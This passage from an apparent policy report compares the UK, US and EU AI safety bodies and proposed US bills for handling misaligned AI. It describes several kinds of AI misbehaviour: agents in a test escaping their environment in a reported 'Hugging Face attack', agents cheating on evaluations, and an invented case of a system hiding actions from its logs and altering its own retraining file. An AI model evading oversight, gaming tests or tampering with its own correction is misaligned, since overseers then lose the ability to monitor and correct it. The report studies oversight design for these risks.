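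The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, within its department for digital policy. The EU's AI Act, passed later that year, gives the Office the strongest formal powers of the three bodies. The Act's preamble includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the serious risks the models pose, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only from August 2026.

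The American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. DSIT, the British science department, reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act |
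| Money | About $80 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", in AP's description | More than 140 planned in 2024, including lawyers and economists |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it |

### What the 2025 renamings changed

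In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all forms of misuse.

The government gave conflicting accounts of how much had changed. In a press release, DSIT (2025) called the announcement a "reset", but a ministerial statement to UK Parliament described the priorities as ones the team had always had. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. But the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security, pointing to a partnership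 with the defence ministry's laboratory.

The institute's later work is better evidence than these statements. Under its new name, it opened a Challenge Fund for outside researchers. In Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, described alignment and human oversight as two of the key open questions in the field. The new name seems to have changed how ministers talked about the institute more than what its researchers studied.

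In Washington, officials changed the AI Safety Institute's priorities as well as its name. They first considered the name Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The final name, chosen in June 2025, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which left out "safety". SSTI, which follows innovation policy, reported that the Commerce Department had adjusted the centre's priorities to make it industry's main point of contact in government. The centre was also to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying of AI models that "we're not going to regulate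 it". But the centre would still test models for dangerous capabilities, which ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed as a continuation of the centre's core mission.

A second American renaming came in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its tasks, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

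The 2025 renaming came with new priorities, but a new president had just taken office, and his appointees could have set the same priorities under the old name. The centre's funding stayed at $10 million throughout. The two governments' experience suggests that a new name is neither necessary nor sufficient for changing what an AI body does, though it can indicate what ministers want.

### What the bodies work on

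The simplest of the four tests of mission change is to look at where an agency's staff hours and money go. For the British institute, the result is mixed. The work featured on its website includes a study of how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best closed models in cyber skills, and another of how AI models persuade people. Both are mainly about what a person could do with a model.

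But the institute also studies how agents behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In July 2026 it ran tests in which AI agents took actions that no one had authorized. A body concerned only with misuse would have had little reason to study this behavior, so the tests are good evidence that misalignment is part of the institute's work, though they don't show how large a part. An agent that openly oversteps is also easier to study than one that hides its aims.

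Ministers mostly describe the institute in terms other than misalignment. In March 2026 Narayan, the minister responsible, received a parliamentary question about research on AI's ability to evade human control and on models' tendency to take misaligned actions. His answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), began with the institute's work with developers to measure what models can do, and the many vulnerabilities it had found.

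The government's October spending package had a similar emphasis. It gave the institute an extra £120 million, but it also gave £165 million to biosecurity and £130 million to cyber defence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government justified the package by citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement did not divide the institute's share between misuse and misalignment, so the new money could pay for a lot of alignment research or very little.

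The American centre has less room to work on misalignment. Its evaluations are supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A system's hidden aim is hard to demonstrate, so examiners who follow that instruction have a reason not to look for one. The remit does cover "covert, malicious behavior", but only in foreign adversaries' systems, where the usual suspicion is that a person put it there. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, none of which concerns a system's own aims: spreading the use of AI in the US economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

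More money might not change this. The fiscal 2027 budget request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, but NIST (2026) presented the increase as a way to speed up innovation and secure American dominance of the market.

The best counterexample is the guidance that the centre published in October with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It is for developers whose agents, during training or testing, act without instruction in ways that undermine human oversight. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the ten voluntary practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They draw on NIST's guidance for cybersecurity incidents.

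NIST plans to go further in the same direction by revising its main cybersecurity guidance. The revision would have one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In May 2026, two months before the attack, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. In its report on the workshop, it warns that conventional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

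Handling misalignment through existing security procedures fits it into an agency's current mission, though in a fairly thoughtful way. Developers already have security teams who know these procedures, but those teams may fix the vulnerability an AI agent exploited without asking what behavior its training rewarded.

European rules give misalignment more prominence. The Commission's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess four risks from their most capable models: loss of control, mass-casualty weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. This gives the AI Office an official reason to ask about a system's aims, though the code doesn't show how the office's staff divide their time.

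### Who holds the senior posts

The British institute has had fairly steady leadership. Its directors are Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. In November they wrote directly to the prime minister, and the institute and No 10 published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026). Its senior researchers have included Geoffrey Irving, previously of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist.

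In September the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had worked on governance at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. Her rise suggests that people who specialise in advanced AI can reach senior posts in British government. It is weaker evidence that alignment researchers can. The post also carries no power over model releases.

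The American centre has had much more trouble. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns as its director and removed him within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report described in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns had published research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the centre lost a director who knew misalignment unusually well.

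His successor, Chris Fall, had held research posts in the Navy and the Energy Department. He resigned after three months, though a department official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman has since run the centre while also directing NIST. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*).

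Control of the centre has also been moving towards the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP later reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report to the White House informally. Some people told AP that this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while others feared that officials would tone down its findings to please the industry. Both could happen. Tom Ridge's daily access to President Bush also gave him authority, but that kind of authority lasts only while the president stays interested.

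The AI Office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist who had spent most of her career in the Commission. She knew how to get a regulation written and enforced, which was much of the job in the Office's first years. Judging whether a company's evidence about a model's aims is sound takes different skills. The Office needs people with those skills in posts where lawyers and economists must listen to them.

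### Recruiting people who understand misalignment

Few people have done serious research on misaligned AI, and many of them work for the companies a government would want to examine. Those companies also pay far more than governments do. Kratsios told Congress in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and proposed that they come to the centre for "tours of duty".

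Short tours would bring in people with up-to-date knowledge, and some experts might accept a lower salary for two years but not for twenty. But tours work against a promotion pathway, because someone who plans to return to a laboratory has little reason to compete for the centre's senior posts. They also have some reason not to annoy a future employer. Burns's removal suggests a separate problem, which is that the government rules out a good part of a small field if a past job at one leading laboratory disqualifies a candidate.

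Security rules further limit whom these bodies can hire. Officials who test models for weapons knowledge may need a clearance, which takes time and is hard for foreigners to get. The American centre avoids some of this problem because its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. Misalignment research should also seldom require secret information about weapons. The Commission's staff normally have to be citizens of an EU country, which excludes many researchers in London and San Francisco.

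When fisheries biologists joined the Corps of Engineers, they had colleagues at universities and wildlife agencies who could judge their work. Alignment researchers have some academic colleagues, but AI companies hold much of the field's prestige, computing power and data. A government researcher who signs a weak study may still lose the respect of his peers, but some of those peers work for the company whose system he studied.

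### Access to the models

Examiners also need access to the AI systems. The British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and in June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the institute's agreements with developers are voluntary.

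In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testing institute until the US government had reviewed them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote that Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By mid-October AI minister Kanishka Narayan had announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

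Misalignment makes this dependence worse. Examiners can learn a good deal about misuse by asking a finished model for dangerous help, but to find out why a model acts as it does, they may need its written reasoning, earlier versions, and records of what its training rewarded. OpenAI's training records provided the main evidence that training had contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and no outsider would have had them without the company's consent. The AI Office has an advantage here because the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and access to a model, including its source code, and fine companies that refuse.

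### What counts as a failed evaluation

A model fairly clearly fails a misuse evaluation if it helps someone build a weapon or if a tester gets around its safeguards. There is no equally accepted standard for failing a misalignment evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told AP that evaluators used to check only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake on the way. Evaluators who read every step would catch that mistake, and both the British and American bodies are moving towards such tests. The American centre, for instance, has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations.

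Under the European code, companies set their own criteria for an acceptable level of each risk. The AI Office can judge a company against those criteria and object to criteria that are too lax, but it needs confident technical staff to do so.

None of the three bodies is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release because of a finding about misalignment. This is unsurprising for the British and American bodies, which cannot order a delay. Companies may have fixed problems before release because of these bodies' findings, but outsiders would rarely hear of it. The US government can restrict a model by other means. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, but this followed a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. By December the AI Office had held its full powers for only four months, too short a time to conclude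 that it is reluctant to use them.

### Advice without enforcement

There is a reasonable case for keeping evaluators and enforcers apart. A company that fears a fine will show examiners as little as it can and let its lawyers answer their questions. It can be more open with a body that only gives advice, and may even ask for help with a flaw it doesn't understand. Researchers may also prefer to work for such a body, because they can admit uncertainty without worrying whether a finding will stand up in court. The British institute is the best evidence for this. It gained early access to many models despite having no legal power, and its free testing software, Inspect, has become a standard reference for evaluations.

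However, weak powers did not protect the American centre's credibility. By June 2026 it had reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, and Senator Ted Budd raised these reports in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross (U.S. Senate, 2026). In November AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although it had released an assessment of a Chinese model over the summer and the October guidance. An advisory body's influence depends on people hearing its advice, so companies lose little by ignoring one that can't publish.

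Critics also doubt that published advice is enough. In Parliament, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the British institute's pre-release testing had not stopped the AI model Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She asked whether it was time to review the UK's voluntary approach. The minister replied that a number of the images were already illegal. Dodds's example involves misuse, but her objection is stronger for misalignment, because there is no user to prosecute.

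Companies can also choose other examiners. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation firms, but they can limit these firms' access and end their services. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing would play if companies relied on their own evaluators. A government body could check the private evaluators' work and compare results across companies, but it would need the right to see the same evidence.

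The advisory model therefore works better for finding problems than for deciding what to do about them. The Corps of Engineers' expert reviewers similarly improved the designs but did not change which project the Corps chose. The AI Office can in principle both find problems and decide what to do about them, but companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. To withdraw a model because of its aims, the Office would need evidence that judges would accept, and researchers are still developing methods for producing it.

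## AI governance designs and the conditions they use

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute gives an agency the job of dealing with misaligned AI. Several bills in Congress would, some by creating a new agency and others by giving an existing department a new mandate. All of them lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### A new department

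Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious bill in September. It would ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

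The department would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans.

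Misalignment would therefore be part of the department's work from the start. But being able to deceive is different from having a hidden aim. Many current systems could probably deceive if a user asked them to, and testing that ability would reveal little about what a system does when nobody is watching.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Delay would hurt AI companies, as it hurt drug companies under the 1962 drug law, so they would have a reason to lobby for the department's budget. They would also want the department to open with whatever staff it could find. The quickest source is existing agencies, whose staff would bring their old categories.

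Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, has proposed an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A president usually can't freely dismiss the leaders of an independent agency, although the Supreme Court has narrowed their protection from dismissal in recent years. A cabinet secretary has no such protection, so a Department of Artificial Intelligence could change direction with each president, as FEMA did.

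Neither proposal looks close to passing. The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in both chambers at last report. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the other, a June bill to create a department.

### New powers for existing departments

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department. This official would set minimum standards for companies' safety plans, receive incident reports, and license outside firms to assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

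These orders would be temporary. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and that the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding of risk. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would instead use the Homeland Security Department, acting through its cybersecurity agency. Large AI companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and the department could order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that disobeyed could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

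Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill appeared days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. However, the bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The sponsors evidently had their proposal ready when the policy window opened, as Kingdon would expect.

Other bills would assign work to NIST, the standards institute. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct it to publish standards for organisations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Gottheimer's office, describes the problem as unauthorised agents inside an organisation's network, which could include one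 an employee installed without asking. NIST could handle that within its existing cybersecurity work.

The SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead the testing of models for misuse, so it is less relevant to misalignment than it sounds. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Senator Mark Warner presents the act as a response to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

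Warner's second bill comes closer. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would create an AI risk board based at NIST and give the National Security Agency access to models at least 21 days before release. Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that it would also make government testing mandatory. That would end the dependence on voluntary agreements, although an intelligence agency may look first for what a foreign enemy could do with a model.

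| Bill | Condition it relies on | Main power | Could it stop a system before anyone is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New agency | Approval before release | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Mandate and a new senior post in Commerce | Temporary emergency orders | Only if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mandate for Homeland Security | Shutdown orders | Yes, if the system has concealed something or escaped control |
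| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mandate for NIST | Voluntary standards | No |

### State laws

Some states already have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting such incidents and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

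The choice of office matters because both states gave the work to an agency with another core task. California's emergency office mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It is good at coordinating a response, but there is no emergency to respond to when an AI system is reported to have hidden its actions without hurting anyone. New York's financial regulator routinely examines companies and demands their records, which is closer to the work of investigating misalignment.

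The FRONTIER Act could displace much of this. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new reporting, auditing and transparency requirements on AI developers about catastrophic risks. Trahan is now reworking it. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

### Defining loss of control

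A statutory definition determines which cases officials must take up and which they can defend in court. A 2024 Senate bill proposed an AI Safety Review Office (U.S. Congress). Under the bill, Commerce would have based its recommended changes to the definition of a covered model on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). Officials would therefore have had a clear legal reason to study weapons but little reason to study a system's aims.

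The newer bills address loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act defines it as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill separately covers a system that conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The FRONTIER Act makes loss of control a reportable incident but doesn't define it. California's law also includes loss of control, but only where it causes death or injury, so the federal bill would cover more cases.

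Exceptions can stop a good definition from covering real incidents. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need some exclusion because they deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and would otherwise have to report it. But the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, and the government could have replied that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this dispute because its exclusion covers only deception in an evaluation meant to elicit it.

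The two bills also differ on systems that a company has not released. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that make the system in question available to others, so it may not cover an unreleased model.

### Reports that explain why a system acted

Incident reports alert an agency to a problem, and their contents influence how the agency classifies it. A company filling in a form with spaces for the attacker, the vulnerability and the damage will describe an intrusion. If the form also requires an explanation of the system's behaviour, the company has to look for one, and the agency needs staff who can judge it.

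No federal reporting bill yet clearly requires this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have 72 hours to report the date of the incident, why it qualifies as one, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days but does not specify what the report must contain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would allow seven days and let the Commerce Department decide what companies must include.

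The Under Secretary could use a regulation to add a question about causes. The question would work best in a second report, because a company can rarely explain a system's behaviour within three days. OpenAI took about six weeks to publish its account of the July attack. The second report could cover what the system's training rewarded, whether related models behave the same way, and whether the proposed fix would change the behaviour or only block one route to it.

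Under a useful rule in the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period starts when a company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whether or not its managers draw that conclusion. The government could use this rule to argue that OpenAI knew enough to report in May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet.

The public would learn little from these reports, however. The Under Secretary would send Congress only anonymised totals, once a year from 2028. Agencies tend to work hardest on what Congress can see, and Congress could not easily tell from totals whether anyone had investigated a system's aims.

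### Independent investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. It determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't make rules or fine anyone. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s because the department's own decisions might contribute to an accident.

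The separation helps because investigators don't have to defend an earlier approval or tie the cause to a legal violation. A crash can result from a confusing instrument that met every rule. Similarly, an AI system may act badly because of a training method that no law prohibits. The law also keeps the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to help.

An accident investigation board for AI would need the right to obtain training records and earlier versions of a model. It would also need authority to investigate cases without visible harm, because a model's hidden aim, unlike a plane crash, may cause no obvious damage. A board that waited for deaths before investigating would see few of the most important cases.

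The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security subpoena power, which the new House caucus on AI safety lacks. But the department would also have issued the shutdown order, and an investigation might question whether that order was wise.

### Hiring technical staff

Ordinary federal pay and hiring rules would make it hard for any of these bodies to recruit people who understand misalignment. Congress has let federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, and a 2016 law let the FDA pay more for scientists it had trouble recruiting. Similar authority for AI would let an agency hire specialists quickly and keep them.

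Higher pay alone would not have kept Collin Burns in charge of the American AI centre. A protected authority would also base appointments on technical qualifications, allow dismissals only for stated reasons, and reserve some senior posts for specialists. Reserving posts matters most for an agency's mission because it puts a promotion path for specialists into law, much as Congress did for naval aviators in 1926.

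The current bills do little of this. The AI Kill Switch Act has no hiring provision. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce choose the Under Secretary, and its definition of the post sets no qualifications. Private firms, however, must describe their assessors' technical qualifications before they can get a licence under the bill. Much of the expertise would therefore develop outside the government, as it did when agencies paid consultants to write their environmental studies.

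Some proposals would increase the supply of specialists. Crowell & Moring describes a Warner bill to speed up doctorates in critical technologies and a plan by Representative-elect Scott Wiener to revive the US Digital Service to advise agencies on AI. Both could help with recruitment, but neither would give specialists authority over decisions.

### Powers with a trigger

A trigger is a stated event after which an agency must act or gains a new power. Without one, an agency that may act at any time can always find a reason to wait. A trigger works best when officials can verify the event without first settling the most difficult question. For example, it is easier to establish whether an AI system altered its logs than whether it intends to escape control.

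The Kill Switch Act has the better trigger for misalignment because concealment is enough to meet it, even without harm. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report some cases of deception, but the Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Many warning signs would therefore be serious enough to report but not to justify a suspension.

In both bills the secretary "may" issue an order, so the trigger permits action without requiring it. The FRONTIER Act does require an outside firm to refer a model to the secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The referral would make it hard for the secretary to claim ignorance, but the secretary could still decline to act.

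A trigger can also be too sensitive. If every altered log led automatically to a shutdown, companies might look less carefully for altered logs, and hospitals or banks that relied on a system could lose it over a minor fault. The Kill Switch Act requires orders to be proportionate and has officials consider milder steps first, such as slowing a system or switching to an earlier version.

### Alerts and embedded evaluators

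Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientific experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the Act's most closely regulated category. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the company to act.

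Like the biologists at the Army Corps of Engineers, the panel's members answer partly to their own disciplines, and the Commission would find a written alert from them awkward to ignore. But the Commission appoints the experts and can decline to use its powers after an alert, and no outside judge automatically reviews that choice. The panel also needs evidence, and although it can ask the Commission to request information from a company, it first has to know enough to ask.

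Embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working inside a company, would have that knowledge sooner because they can watch a system during training instead of receiving the finished product shortly before release. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator might have noticed that OpenAI's training was rewarding agents for probing their limits.

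Nuclear inspectors who work at a plant have similar advantages, but they work for the government. An evaluator invited by a company may hesitate to offend it, and the company can end the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors would have a firmer position. The largest developers would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff, and the assessors would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The companies would still choose and pay the assessors, so the bill requires proof of their independence and an annual GAO audit of the market.

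### One report sent to four bodies

Suppose a very large developer discovers, two weeks after releasing a system, that the system has been leaving some of its actions out of its logs. In one of those actions, it altered a file that the company would have used to retrain it. No user asked for this, and nobody has been harmed. The company writes an accurate report. This case is invented, and the table assumes that the bills have become law as introduced.

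| Recipient | Who reads it first | What they may order |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Staff who monitor advanced systems | Removal of the dangerous capability, or withdrawal if the ban applies |
| Commerce | The Under Secretary for AI Security | A new outside assessment; only the Secretary can suspend the system |
| Homeland Security | The cybersecurity agency | Restriction or shutdown |
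| Independent investigator | Accident investigators | Production of evidence, but no change to the system |

The new department already lists deception as a prohibited trait, so its staff would have to take the report seriously. Absorption could occur when they decide whether the problem is solved. They might have the company retrain the system until it stops leaving actions out of its logs in tests, but a system that had only learned to hide its actions better would pass. The company may also hesitate to send the report, since violating the ban could lead to 20 years in prison or the end of the business.

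At Commerce, the company's lawyers would first decide whether to report the altered file. Deception counts as a reportable incident only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and one altered file may not seem to meet that standard. If the lawyers report it anyway, perhaps as a loss of control, the Under Secretary must review it and can order an outside assessment. The assessors would probably find a weakness in the company's monitoring and recommend a repair. The Secretary would have little basis for suspending the system, because nothing suggests an imminent threat to the lives of 50 people. The case could close with better monitoring but no explanation of why the system changed the file.

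Homeland Security has the clearest authority, since hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism is enough to qualify as an incident. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a shutdown while the company preserved the model and its records. But the people reviewing the incident would be cybersecurity specialists, who are used to looking for an intruder and a vulnerability. The audit that the bill requires after an order would check whether the company had obeyed it. Officials could use their subpoenas to find out why the system acted as it did, but they could meet every deadline without doing so.

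An independent investigator would start with that question, because explaining events is its core task. It would seek the training records and test whether earlier versions of the system behaved the same way. It might still absorb the case if it recruited mostly from computer forensics or relied too much on the company's engineers to interpret the evidence. Its main weakness is that the system could stay in use throughout the investigation, and the company could reject the investigator's recommendations afterwards.

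In the strongest combination, Homeland Security or Commerce could temporarily stop the system, and independent investigators would explain its behaviour before the regulator allowed it back into use. This would cost more than any of the four designs alone, and the regulator and the investigators could disagree about who gets the evidence first.

### The case for existing authorities

Opponents of new regulators have recent evidence that existing powers can be strong. On June 12, 2026, without a new statute or agency, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which were among the most advanced AI systems. According to Sen. Warner's office (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

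Forkast, a trade news site, reports that all G20 members also endorsed this approach in September, in principles that advise against new AI-specific regulators and favour each sector's existing rules. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem." A hospital regulator knows more about hospitals than an AI department would, and most uses of AI probably raise problems that sector regulators can recognise.

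A new regulator could also delay valuable work. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that the Sanders-Casar ban would give up medical advances, scientific research and lower costs for families. Drug regulation gives this objection some historical support. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that new drug introductions fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments, though other researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who is worried about superintelligence, also has reservations about the ban and told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

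Capture is another risk. A regulator that deals with only a few companies, and hires from them, may come to see their interests as its own. The companies could also use complicated rules to keep out smaller rivals. But existing departments face the same pressure, and promoting American business is one of the Commerce Department's main jobs.

The June order shows the strength and limits of existing authority. Commerce acted quickly, but it used a power over foreigners' access that did not fit the problem, and it did not disclose its reasons at first. The concern later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way for a user to get around a model's safeguards, which is misuse, not misalignment. The power to switch off a model is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether the model has aims of its own.

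The opposing case is therefore strongest against the ban and the long pause. It is much weaker against reports that explain causes and against independent investigators. These would add some cost but would not require a company to get permission before developing a system.

### Which committee decides

Congress assigns bills to committees according to the agencies and laws they affect, so the agency a bill chooses helps determine which committees consider it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent that bill to both its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee. The Sanders-Casar bill went to the House oversight committee, because it would create a department, and to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act, so it would fit yet another committee's jurisdiction.

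Each committee has a reason to prefer a design that gives the work to an agency it oversees. It controls that agency's hearings and can claim credit for its successes. When a bill crosses several committees, more people can also delay it or remove the parts they dislike. A section on why an AI system acted as it did is particularly vulnerable, because misalignment is not an established subject for any committee.

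A joint or select committee could handle the whole subject, and its own staff could learn enough to question an agency's technical claims. But committee leaders are lobbying against a House panel, and they have influence over the colleagues whose votes it would need. Congress has also largely kept oversight of Homeland Security divided, even though the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over it and urged Congress to consolidate them.

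Sponsors can sometimes avoid slow committees by attaching a provision to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. Lau and colleagues describe members of both parties trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. A short reporting duty could pass this way, but a new department probably could not, because it would take powers and money from existing agencies, and the committees that oversee those agencies would notice.
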